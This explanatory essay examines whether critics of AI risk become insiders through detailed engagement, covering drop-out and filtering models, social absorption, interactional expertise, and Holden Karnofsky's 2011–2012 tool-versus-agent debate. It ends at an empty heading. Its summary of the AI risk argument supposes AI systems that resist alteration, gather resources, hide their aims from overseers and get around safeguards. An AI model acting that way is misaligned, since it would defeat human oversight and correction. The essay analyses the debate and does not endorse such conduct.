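# Does detailed engagement turn outside critics of AI risk into insiders?

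## What the question asks, and who counts as an insider

AI risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, chiefly by escaping human control. A community of researchers, donors and campaigners has worked on the claim since the early 2000s, for most of that time with little outside attention. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly, warning about superintelligence, and the subject became national news in the United States.

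AI risk has plenty of critics, but a rebuttal carries weight only if its author knows the arguments. Learning them takes a lot of reading, much of it in places the community runs, and people who know the arguments well often end up working in the field. This may be because the arguments are good, but learning them might also change people for other reasons, or people who are unimpressed might stop reading early. So the fact that most specialists in AI risk believe in it does not by itself show how far to defer to them.

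### The argument in brief

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* introduces newcomers to the usual argument for AI risk, which is roughly as follows. Companies build AI systems that can plan and act over long periods better than people can. The systems' goals come from training rather than being written directly, and they may differ from what the makers wanted. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from altering it. So a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to get around its safeguards. If it is capable enough, it succeeds, and people lose control of what happens next, perhaps permanently.

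Philosophers have written stricter versions of the argument. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises one by Dung, which has four premises and concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

The step about survival and resources is called instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals lead to the same useful sub-goals. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), it is the most common reason for believing that a misaligned system may disempower humanity. It is also the step that some critics dispute most. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to support the argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reads earlier papers by Thorstad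 and Gallow as showing that the claim still lacked a satisfactory general formalisation. The people who make the case for AI risk hedge too. Zershaaneh, introducing the 80,000 Hours article on LessWrong in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power*, described the empirical support for it as "far from definitive".

Thorstad's objection required knowledge that people don't get from newspapers. He had to work through a set of theorems about power-seeking, including a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

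### What a newcomer has to learn, and where

Besides instrumental convergence, a newcomer meets reward hacking (a system collects its reward without doing the task its makers intended), scheming (a system hides its aims from its overseers) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network). Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) had to explain "p(doom)" to its audience as the probability that AI kills us all. Some of the talk is harder to explain. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 where one sign read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID". Only people who remember the words OpenAI's board used when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 will get the joke.

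Even specialists have not settled what some of their terms mean. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that writing on loss of control often doesn't explain what control is. A critic cannot look up such a term and has to learn it from the people who use it.

Many of those people write on LessWrong, a web forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason without bias and owe much of their interest in AI to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its stricter offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors only once they have gained "significant trust" from existing members. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that one suggested way to earn this trust is posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and that having a job in alignment is not enough.

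A critic could publish in an academic venue instead, but the reply may not reach the people it addresses. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in machine-learning venues. One reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Federal agencies in the United States have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations turn to private donors, very often ones with strong ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which by Transformer's count has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) An invitation to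 mathematicians, *Math for AI safety* (2026), lists current ways into the field. MATS and SPAR pair beginners with mentors for a first research project. Researchers can also work at institutes such as ARC, CHAI and FAR AI, many of which run longer fellowships or visitor programmes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers too. The invitation also lists the UK government's AI Security Institute as a funder, so the money is no longer all private.

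Much of the money available to people who want paid time to study AI risk in detail, and have no university post, comes from donors who already take the risk seriously. This alone does not show that the field buys its critics. MATS has plenty of willing applicants, since applications have grown about twentyfold in three years and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Joining the field can also mean earning less. Marketplace met Matthew Khoriaty, who had turned down a job at Amazon with a salary of nearly $200,000 for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay.

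The main academic study of the AI safety community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They examined four sites where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums together with career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", which shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and takes a job building language models. The student notices only later how far one community has influenced these decisions.

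Some real biographies look much like that. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley’s AI Obsession* (2023) profiled Sonia Joseph, who read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at 14, looked for his other writing, and moved to the Bay Area to work in AI research soon after finishing her degree in 2019. The scene had seemed sprawling online, but she found it tight-knit in person, with people working together, living together and investing in one another's companies.

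But Joseph arrived as an enthusiast, and so does the imagined student. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community develops and maintains itself, not whether it changes the minds of people who come to argue with it.

### Critics, insiders and informed outsiders

A critic is someone who has argued publicly that the case for AI risk, or a main argument in it, is wrong or overstated. This definition covers people with little else in common. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) includes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster and has called fears of extinction overblown. Other critics are academics who think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI systems already cause. Many critics have never tried to answer the arguments in detail, so their cases cannot show how detailed engagement affects people.

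An insider is someone whose job, funding or main audience is in the AI safety community, whatever that person believes. A professor on a state salary is an insider if the readers who matter most to her work are on LessWrong. An engineer who improves the billing system at OpenAI is not, unless his funding or main audience is in the community.

An informed outsider can state the community's arguments to its members' satisfaction but does not depend on them for a job, funding or an audience. The first condition is demanding, because insiders who read the critic's summary must agree that it describes their view.

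Under these definitions, a critic can become an insider without conceding anything, so any changes in belief, vocabulary and affiliation need separate scores. Belief is what the person thinks about AI risk, ideally stated as a probability before and after the engagement. Vocabulary is whether the person has come to argue in the community's terms. Affiliation is who pays the person and who publishes and reads their work.

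Affiliation, vocabulary and belief do not always change together. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, a 2023 essay on the study's findings, Shazeda Ahmed noted that a growing number of people enter AI safety with no attachment to effective altruism or to the study of extinction risks. They still have to pass through institutions that those ideas have shaped. Such a person's affiliation changes, and their vocabulary probably does too, but their beliefs may not. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who study language models, gave mundane reasons why some of their colleagues took up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

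Disliking the community doesn't show what someone believes about AI risk either. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, a Talking Points Memo writer called the popular versions of the community's philosophy a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas, but granted that this does not make AI safe. Insiders also disagree with each other. At the picnic that Marketplace visited, one guest agreed that safety is an engineering problem, while a protest organiser told her he strongly disagreed and wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development.

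Classifying critics only as "converted" or "not converted" would hide these distinctions. It would treat a sceptic who takes a safety job as evidence that the arguments were persuasive, and would miss a professor who becomes frightened but stays in the same department.

### Fluency without membership

The best evidence that outsiders can master a field's language without joining the field comes from the sociology of science. If they couldn't, the only competent critics of AI risk would already be insiders.

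Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to speak a specialist group's language. A person can have it without "contributory expertise", the ability to do the group's work. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that a community needs both language and practice to develop its understanding of the world, but an individual can acquire that understanding through talk alone. The strongest version of their claim is that, in principle, no test confined to language could distinguish such a person from a full practitioner.

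In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) tested the idea with imitation games, in which a judge questions a practitioner and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. Colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, could pass as people who see it. The researchers reported that the speech of well-socialised people was indistinguishable from that of practitioners.

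Collins also tested himself. From the mid-1990s he had spent about a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, but he could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus. In the first test, recounted in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he and a physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to say which was which. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist. In 2015 he took a harder version, with eight questions worth 32 points in total. Gravitational-wave physicists, who did not know whose answers they were marking, gave their own colleagues an average of 27 and Collins 25. Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department got 19, and two social scientists who knew his work got 17.

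This evidence comes from one man and two tests, the first of which left out mathematics. Still, Collins could use what he had learned to disagree with insiders. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, over whether a small prototype had taught the team enough about noise to build the full-size machines. Barish said the prototype lacked only the extra length. Collins asked whether it had run in the configuration planned for the big detectors. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, though he classed it as technical rather than fundamental. The exchange shows how an informed outsider can raise an objection in the field's own terms that an insider has to answer.

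Collins needed extensive contact with the physicists to become fluent, and that contact changed how he felt about them. In the busiest years he went to nearly every conference they held, and he writes that he "got to like them and like their project". His affiliation hardly changed, since he kept his post in sociology. Fluency fades without continued contact. In the 2015 test, he was sure the physicists had one answer wrong, but found after many inquiries that the field's view had changed since he was last close to it.

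Collins's experience gives a reason to doubt that a critic of AI risk can get by with less contact just because this community puts so much of its argument in public posts. As his contact lapsed, he most missed knowing whom to take seriously. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field Collins studied whose credibility had collapsed, published a respectable-looking paper. When Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it. No outsider could have learned from the text that it was safe to ignore. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Ahmed et al., 2026) reports that the AI safety community also relies heavily on trust and reputation. A critic who only reads could easily spend a year refuting an argument that insiders dropped long ago.

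Another difference from physics is that much of the work on AI risk is argument, which makes it harder for critics to stay outside the field. Collins could talk about physics for years without doing any, because the work consisted of calculations and apparatus. A critic who posts a strong reply on LessWrong has already contributed to the field, and if the best responses come from there, the critic's main audience may soon be there too.

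## Three explanations of why the well informed are often believers

People who know the case for AI risk in detail mostly accept it. The obvious explanation is that the case is good, so critics who study it find reasons to change their minds. A critic might be unable to answer the arguments, or something might happen that he had said was decades away.

Another possible explanation is that the community absorbs the critic. He learns its terms, posts on its forums and makes friends there, and this changes his views whether or not the arguments are good. He may not notice, because he has also learned the arguments and can give them as his reasons.

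If the explanation is filtering, detailed engagement changes hardly anyone's mind. People who find the first arguments weak stop reading, and those who continue were inclined to agree from the start. A poll of the well informed then mostly measures who kept reading.

Whether the well informed are mostly believers also depends on what they are informed about. Someone who has read hundreds of papers on training neural networks but nothing on LessWrong knows a lot about AI and may be much less worried about its risks.

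### The drop-out argument

Philip Trammell set out the filtering explanation in a blog post, which *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quoted and extended on LessWrong. Trammell is an economist at Epoch AI and at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, according to Forethought's page *Philip Trammell*, and his research includes work on existential risk and growth, so he takes the subject seriously.

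It starts when a person hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Trammell's examples are that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and that Sikhism is true. Each person judges the strength of the arguments with a random error that averages zero, so some people overrate them and others underrate them. People who are unimpressed leave, while those who are impressed enough explain what still bothers them, and the evangelist (or a search engine) replies with a second round of arguments. The process then repeats.

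After a few rounds, most of the people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, because those arguments only reached people who already liked the shallower ones. Trammell adds that most people would remain unpersuaded if they were picked at random and forced to hear all the arguments.

Suppose 1,000 newcomers start and half the remaining listeners leave after each of five rounds, so that about 31 people hear the whole case. They stayed because they liked every part of it, so nearly all of them believe. A visitor who polled them would conclude that deep study leads to belief, although studying the case converted nobody.

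The random error also makes the arguments look better to the people who stay. Suppose each of the five arguments deserves 5 points, and readers' scores scatter around 5 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Readers go on to the next argument only if they score the current one 5 or more, so half the audience again leaves each time. Those who finish all five believe the conclusion if their scores average at least 6. The 31 who finish give an average score of about 6.6, and about 87% of them believe the conclusion. If no one had been able to leave, all 1,000 readers would have given the same five arguments an average score of 5, and only about 13% would have believed the conclusion.

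These numbers are invented, and the model is crude in at least two ways. It assumes that people hear the arguments in a fixed order, which few do. Charlie Steiner raised this under Noosphere89's post but thought it made little difference, because people who engage with all the arguments at once, at different rates, can still get fed up and leave. More seriously, the model treats each reader's errors as independent from round to round, but a taste for this kind of argument probably lasts. If it does, most of the people who will ever leave do so early, and the later rounds lose few listeners. More people would then finish, though they would still be an unusual group.

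### Ten steps that nearly everyone accepts

Trammell found a variant of the argument more disturbing. It concerns a long, fuzzy inference in which each step looks plausible on its own. The usual case for AI risk fits this description quite well.

Suppose an argument has ten steps and 90% of people accept each one, independently of the others. Then about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power) accept all ten. Out of 1,000 people, roughly 349 become believers. If the other 651, the sceptics, leave at the first step they reject, 100 leave at step one, 90 at step two, and so on down to about 39 at step ten.

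Suppose a believer meets a sceptic who left at step four. He explains his objection, and she correctly replies that nine people in ten would disagree with him. She could say the same to the sceptic who left at step seven, and to every other sceptic she meets. Taken one at a time, the sceptics all seem to have made a mistake that almost anyone can see, yet they outnumber the believers by nearly two to one. Trammell calls this an "extremely secure-feeling position", and the believer can be in it whether or not the conclusion is true.

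Some sceptics make a similar point about probability rather than about people. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, complaining that doomsday scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies". Someone who thinks each of ten steps is 90% likely, given that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a probability of about 35%. That is a good reason not to be certain of doom, but a 35% chance of losing control of the future would still be extremely serious. To get below 1% this way, a sceptic has to rate the steps at about 60% each, and that requires objections to particular steps.

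Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks the risk is real, would also deny that there is only one chain. He writes that there are endless routes to a dangerous AI, including deliberate design by someone malicious, and that some sceptics find a weakness in one route and then argue as if they had ruled out all of them. Several separate routes are much harder to rule out than one. But many of the routes share steps, such as the system becoming capable enough to overpower the people trying to stop it, and a critic who refutes a shared step rules out every route that depends on it.

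The ten-step example also assumes that sceptics leave at random steps. Yampolskiy's taxonomy gives this some support, listing about 35 objections in six groups, from "Superintelligence is Impossible" to "We can Always just Turn it Off". An older list gives less support. Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected answers to individual sceptics in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015) and labelled each by the topics in dispute. The first four entries are his replies to a group of commentators on Edge.org, the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, and the economist Alex Tabarrok. All four carry the label "timelines", so these sceptics, at least, were leaving at the same step.

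The 35% figure assumes that people's objections to different steps are independent, and they probably are not. If the same people tend to object to many steps, the share who accept the whole argument is closer to the share who accept each step. In the extreme case, the same 100 people reject every step and the other 900 accept all ten. A believer would then be right to think that most people who considered the full case would agree with her.

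### What agreement among the engaged can show

The drop-out argument gives no reason to think that AI risk is false. If the arguments for a true claim keep 60% of listeners at each of five rounds, and the arguments for a false claim keep 40%, then out of 1,000 newcomers to each, about 78 hear the whole case for the true claim and about 10 hear the whole case for the false one. Nearly everyone in both groups believes the claim, so we can't learn which claim is true by polling the people who finished. Knowing how many started and how many left would help a great deal, but people who stop halfway through a post about instrumental convergence do not leave a record.

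The same thing happens with true claims that are hard to understand, because good arguments can look bad to a newcomer. In *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader recalled that many arguments in the field of development had seemed dumb until they learned the background in graduate courses. The reader added that giving outsiders all the context would turn forum posts into technical books of several hundred pages. A student who left after the first seminar would have had a low opinion of the field, even though its arguments may have been right.

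Noosphere89 thinks that differences in ability make the problem worse. If a few people contribute far more than everyone else, a small group with an extreme view may have seen something that others can't follow, or it may be the product of a filter, and outsiders can't easily tell which. But a passage that Noosphere89 quotes in support makes the first explanation less plausible for AI. The speaker thinks that output depends less on exceptional ability in machine learning than in pure mathematics or theoretical physics, because so much of the progress has come from experiment and engineering. If that is right, many competent people should be able to follow a good argument about AI systems.

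Filtering does less damage where experiments can correct the people who remain. A chemist may have entered chemistry because she loved it, but her reactions still have to work. The forum post *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* worries that much of the thinking on AI risk lacks this protection, because the arguments are so qualitative. Its list of vulnerable claims includes instrumental convergence, the independence of a system's intelligence from its goals, and what present and future AI agents can do. (The writer agrees with some of the claims on the list, which is a point in the post's favour.)

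Some of these claims are easier to test than others, though. Anyone can test what present AI agents can do, including a sceptic who left the debate years ago because the systems looked stupid. The claims about goals are harder to check, and nobody wants to test directly whether people would permanently lose control.

### Critics who engage badly

Many insiders would answer that they have read the critics and found their arguments weak. Raemon gave this answer under Noosphere89's post. Raemon had held back from fully accepting AI risk because the arguments were complicated, and a clever argument might be convincing without being true. One thing that changed this over four years was reading the critics, including the economist Robin Hanson. Raemon thought they had engaged but "didn't seem to even understand or address the main points."

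This common and sensible way to treat a dispute can fail, because the ten-step example predicts that each critic's objection will look wrong even to someone who believes a false conclusion. Filtering also predicts that most published criticism will be shallow, because people who leave after the first round write about that round. Objections that might work against the fourth round would have to come from people who got that far, and few of them want to object.

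Still, a critic who misdescribes a step in the argument does deserve less weight. If he says that the argument requires machines to hate people, a reader with no stake in the matter can check the texts and see that it doesn't. But if he describes the step correctly and thinks it false, a believer's opinion that he is wrong adds very little, since she would not be a believer if she agreed with him.

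Raemon concedes that some critics now address most of the real points. None has persuaded Raemon that AI isn't extremely risky, though some offer ways of looking at the problem that might change what people should do about it. Noosphere89 accepts that poor criticism is some evidence for the arguments, but maintains that selection is so strong and so hard to remove that nobody can learn much this way.

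Another forum member, 1a3orn, took the point further in an exchange that Noosphere89 quotes. A movement with worse early arguments will face fewer objections to its later ones. 1a3orn compared this to advance-fee fraud, where an absurd opening letter drives off everyone except the people likely to pay. A rude leader can have the same effect, because critics stop reading him and his followers conclude that nobody can refute him. 1a3orn did not accuse anyone of planning this, but argued that belief systems last longer when they repel their critics early. On this account, the deepest arguments have had the least hostile testing, which is a problem because believers tend to refer persistent critics to them.

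### Telling critics to read more

Yampolskiy thinks the sceptics are the ones who haven't studied the subject. He writes that many people who comment on AI safety seem completely unaware of the literature, its leading researchers and their concerns. Others know a little, but have met only weak versions of the arguments and feel entitled to dismiss the rest. He extends this criticism to AI researchers, most of whom don't work on safety, and compares them to a cement expert asked where to place emergency exits.

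He has a point about ignorance. An objection that an introductory textbook answers does not deserve much time, and the sceptics he quotes call their opponents "AI weenies" and worse. His remedy is also moderate, since he admits that nobody can read everything now and asks critics only to know the top books or survey papers.

Yampolskiy's appeal to expertise is less convincing. He describes sceptics as people who doubt the consensus of the AI safety community, and he cites open letters signed by thousands of practitioners and the formation of industry coalitions as evidence of that consensus. But people usually go into safety research because they already think there is a danger. If only safety researchers count as experts, the experts will agree about the danger whether or not it is real. Oncologists also agree that cancer is dangerous, but outsiders can see that for themselves. Yampolskiy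 partly accepts this objection. He reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems, and grants that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker.

Critics call the demand that they read more the "courtier's reply," a term the biologist PZ Myers coined in 2006 to defend Richard Dawkins from the charge that he had not studied enough theology. In Myers's parody, a man says that the emperor is naked, and a courtier scolds him for not having read the learned works on the emperor's boots. Reading them would not help the man judge whether the emperor is wearing boots.

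A surgeon can fairly make the same demand of someone who has never opened a medical book and wants to correct her technique. One difference is that a person who knows no anatomy can still count how many of her patients recover, and so has a reason to trust her reading list before starting on it. AI safety is somewhere between the surgeon and the courtier. Researchers can show an outsider a current system misbehaving, but the conclusion about human extinction still rests on argument.

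It also matters whether a critic can ever finish the reading. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they would like to answer the people who accuse their company, Mechanize, of helping to destroy the world. They complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community. A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to their insistence on empirical evidence, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had anticipated that move in his essays, and linked to LessWrong.

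The reader may well have been right that Yudkowsky discussed it. But to critics the exchange looks endless, with the next answer always in another linked text. In a fair test, insiders would name a short list of texts in advance and agree that a critic who had read them and still disagreed deserved a proper reply.

### How engagement could change someone

Filtering can explain why the well informed are often believers even if nobody changes their mind, but absorption requires people to change theirs. *Arguing on whose terms?*, an essay hosted by the University of Illinois, suggests three ways this could happen. People begin to believe an assumption when they hear it over and over without any defence of it. They lose arguments when they lack the other side's intellectual tools. And arguing with the wrong tools can make them feel insane.

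For AI risk, the assumption might be in the word "goal". A critic who spends a year arguing about which goals an AI system will have may stop asking whether it has goals in the sense the argument requires. He could win several of these debates and still end up believing more of the argument than before.

The essay gives little support for this. It compares the process to advertising, propaganda and emotional abuse, but a professor reading forum posts is not in a similar position to an abused spouse. She can stop reading, and she has colleagues who will tell her the ideas are nonsense.

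Some people also spend a lot of time among believers without becoming one. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is by a data scientist who organised activities for the effective altruism group in Finland in her spare time. She tried to get more involved in effective altruism while struggling to understand why others in it were so worried about AI, and wrote the essay to find out what was stopping her from thinking clearly about it. If social contact were enough to produce belief, she should have come to share their worry, but she had not. One person can't show that absorption is rare, but her case does show that someone can become very involved without either converting or dropping out.

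Absorption does not always make people more worried. Yampolskiy uses it against sceptics in the AI industry, quoting Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. If a safety researcher at an AI company has friends who fear extinction, they might make her more worried, while her employer, which earns its money by building the technology, might make her less worried. Anyone who explains a change of mind by absorption therefore has to say which group absorbed the person.

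The explanations can also reinforce each other. Few newcomers check every step themselves, and many are impressed that so many clever people are worried, which makes them more willing to keep listening to the arguments. The agreement that filtering produced thus gives newcomers a reason to stay, and those who stay make friends in the group.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation makes different predictions about a case.

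| Question about the case | Reasons | Absorption | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the same person change their mind? | Yes | Yes | Rarely; the believers leaned that way already |
| What changed first? | Belief, with a new job or audience later if at all | Vocabulary and affiliation, then belief | Affiliation, with belief much as it was |
| What did the change follow? | An argument, a result or an event | New colleagues, friends, readers or funding | There is little change to explain |
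| What happens when leaving early is not an easy option? | Many sceptics move towards the claim, if the case is good | Sceptics move if they form ties with believers | Most sceptics hear everything and stay sceptical |

The order of events is useful evidence but easy to misread. Even people persuaded by reasons will often change their vocabulary first, because nobody can find an argument convincing before learning what its words mean. The timing of a change in affiliation is more informative. If someone takes a safety job in March and first expresses alarm in October, the job may have influenced them. It is much harder to attribute the alarm to the job if the alarm came first and the person lost something because of it.

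A critic's own account of why he changed his mind does not settle much, because he would sincerely cite arguments even if he had been absorbed into the group socially. His account is stronger evidence if he said beforehand what would change his mind and it then happened, or if he can point to an event that outsiders also saw. Absorption is a less likely explanation when several people in different places, with different friends, all change their minds in the same few months.

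We can use biographies to test the reasons explanation against the absorption explanation, but they provide little evidence about filtering. Someone who read two posts, found the idea silly and went back to work has no biography as a former critic of AI risk. To learn what such people would have come to believe, researchers have to keep them engaged, or at least discourage them from leaving, as they did when they paid sceptical forecasters to debate the subject for eight weeks. Field's survey, which put the arguments to AI researchers, is a lighter test of the same kind. Both include only people who agreed to take part, so some filtering happens before the studies begin.

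## Holden Karnofsky: from critic of the Singularity Institute to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky had known the argument for AI risk for five years when he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, which made that argument. Within another four years he was directing grants to reducing AI risk, and he has since joined Anthropic. His example is useful because he wrote down his objections before he changed his mind and explained his reasons afterwards.

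### Doubts at GiveWell

In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence that they work. The same year he met people who told him about Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, a charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled that extremely powerful AI had immediately seemed possible to him and that he had thought it might be one of the most important developments in history. He had also seen no particular reason to assume that it would share human values.

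He still gave the institute little weight, mainly because nobody with relevant expertise seemed to endorse it. He took this to mean that strong counterarguments existed, even if he did not know what they were. The staff also thought they might build a general AI well before anyone else, which he found unrealistic. Many supporters told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. He rejected this argument (a form of what philosophers call Pascal's mugging), and so did the institute's leaders.

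Karnofsky stayed because he enjoyed the subject and the company, although if filtering were at work, we would expect someone so unimpressed to leave. He liked the community's blogs and its habit of reasoning as explicitly as possible, and he spent some of his own time getting to know its members in New York.

### A program that only reports

In May 2011 Karnofsky called Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute who had helped create Skype. They continued the argument by email for about six weeks and then agreed to publish it (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

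Karnofsky asked why anyone who could build a machine to predict the results of actions would also let it act. His example was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. He sketched a program that goes through a list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, and scores each outcome by how well it fits what the user asked for. It then displays the best action and its likely consequences, and its code contains no instructions to do anything else. Only the prediction function would need to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he imagined it as the human method of prediction running on better hardware.

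Tallinn replied that someone could turn this program into an agent by adding a short "master" program, which would query it for the best action, carry out that action and repeat. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries it for which data to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen. He expected competition to push developers in this direction, since waiting for a human wastes time. He also distrusted the prediction function, because Karnofsky had put all the intelligence there, so any danger that came with intelligence would be there too.

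Karnofsky granted that adding the loop would probably be easy, but he did not expect people to do it until they were very confident that it was safe. He worried more about greedy or malicious users, because they could simply ask the program how to take over the world and would have no interest in the institute's research.

Near the end, Tallinn said he thought Karnofsky had to believe, with at least 99% probability, that the first general AI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to make an agent. Tallinn gave this less than 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably less than 1% given the other evidence. Karnofsky answered that this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn's objection resembles a common complaint from sceptics, that the case for AI risk depends on a long chain of steps.

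### The 2012 critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He posted it only on LessWrong, because he thought everyone who cared would see it there. By then he had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, which run to more than a million words. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or were mistakes that the institute had never answered in clear writing. Karnofsky printed this response at the top of the piece. Since the head of the institute he was criticising responded this way, Karnofsky was very close to being an informed outsider.

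His first objection was to the institute's main plan, to work out how to give an AI a "Friendly" utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a system that maximises it chooses the action it expects to produce the highest number. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built such a system, had an argument for its safety that looked airtight, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check it. He put the probability of a catastrophe above 90% if the institute then switched the system on.

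He saw several ways it could go wrong. The programmers might fail to express their values correctly in the formal language. They might express them correctly, but the values themselves might lead to terrible results. Or the values might be fine, but the system's model of the world might contain a flaw that nobody would notice until the system had already made large changes. On the institute's own account, a small error in any of these could be fatal. The institute would have no chance to experiment first, and he quoted a comparison with cryptography, where, after decades of practice, researchers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong.

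Karnofsky was more pessimistic on this point than the people he criticised. Yudkowsky later asked how anyone could be 90% confident in advance that so many careful people would miss something.

The second objection concerned the distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action and the reasons for it. If programmers can separate the calculation from carrying out the action, they can choose to build a tool. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software worked as a tool or easily could, so people should expect the same of advanced AI. A powerful tool could help researchers solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent. He argued that by concentrating on agents, the institute was making a catastrophe more likely, if it was having any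 effect at all.

People had often referred Karnofsky to a paper in which Steve Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems will have certain drives. Karnofsky noticed that Omohundro had defined AI as something that has goals and acts on them, and so had assumed what Karnofsky was disputing. If critics absorb assumptions along with vocabulary, he should have absorbed this one, but after five years of contact he had not.

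His third objection was that the institute's work would probably be irrelevant. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would seem meaningless or unimportant by the time it was needed. Specialised AI might have transformed the world before then. Good behaviour might also come with capability, since programmers judged a product such as Siri by how helpful it was and didn't measure its intelligence separately.

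Karnofsky granted most of the rest of the institute's case. He had other doubts, including how soon general AI would arrive, how powerful it would be, and whether it would attack people or bargain with them, but he wrote that he would have found the case strong if these had been his only objections. He also already thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for donors, so his views later changed less than the word "critic" suggests.

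In the rest of the post, Karnofsky criticised the institute as an organisation for publishing little, claiming special insight into rationality without the achievements to match, and losing $118,803 to theft in a year when its budget was $541,080. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

### The replies

Muehlhauser conceded Karnofsky's criticism of the institute's management. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, he listed what had changed since September 2011, including a donor database, a strategic plan and regular checks on the bank accounts. He added that many of these improvements came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

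Yudkowsky answered the tool argument in June 2012. He pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner for the whole world would have to search selectively among far more options, so its plan would depend on its search method as well as on what the user wanted. People might also be unable to check the result, for example if it was a DNA sequence for a protein that would supposedly cure cancer. He thought designing a safe tool would take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent, and the institute hoped to collect that expertise.

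He also disputed the claim that most software makes suggestions. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the orders. People notice the software that consults them, but programmers leave humans out wherever they are too slow or add too little. In July, Muehlhauser made the related point that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh might still build an agent.

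Karnofsky responded with a more formal version of his idea that used AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that is far too demanding for any real computer to run. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI only predicts its own sensory inputs, and that its programmers would have no idea what its internal models referred to. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, and its developers had still made it understandable. They never agreed on whether ordinary software is a good guide to general AI.

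This exchange was about as detailed as engagement gets, and it took place on the community's own forum with goodwill on both sides. It did not convert Karnofsky, and his 2016 list of what changed his mind does not include either reply.

### Tools and agents today

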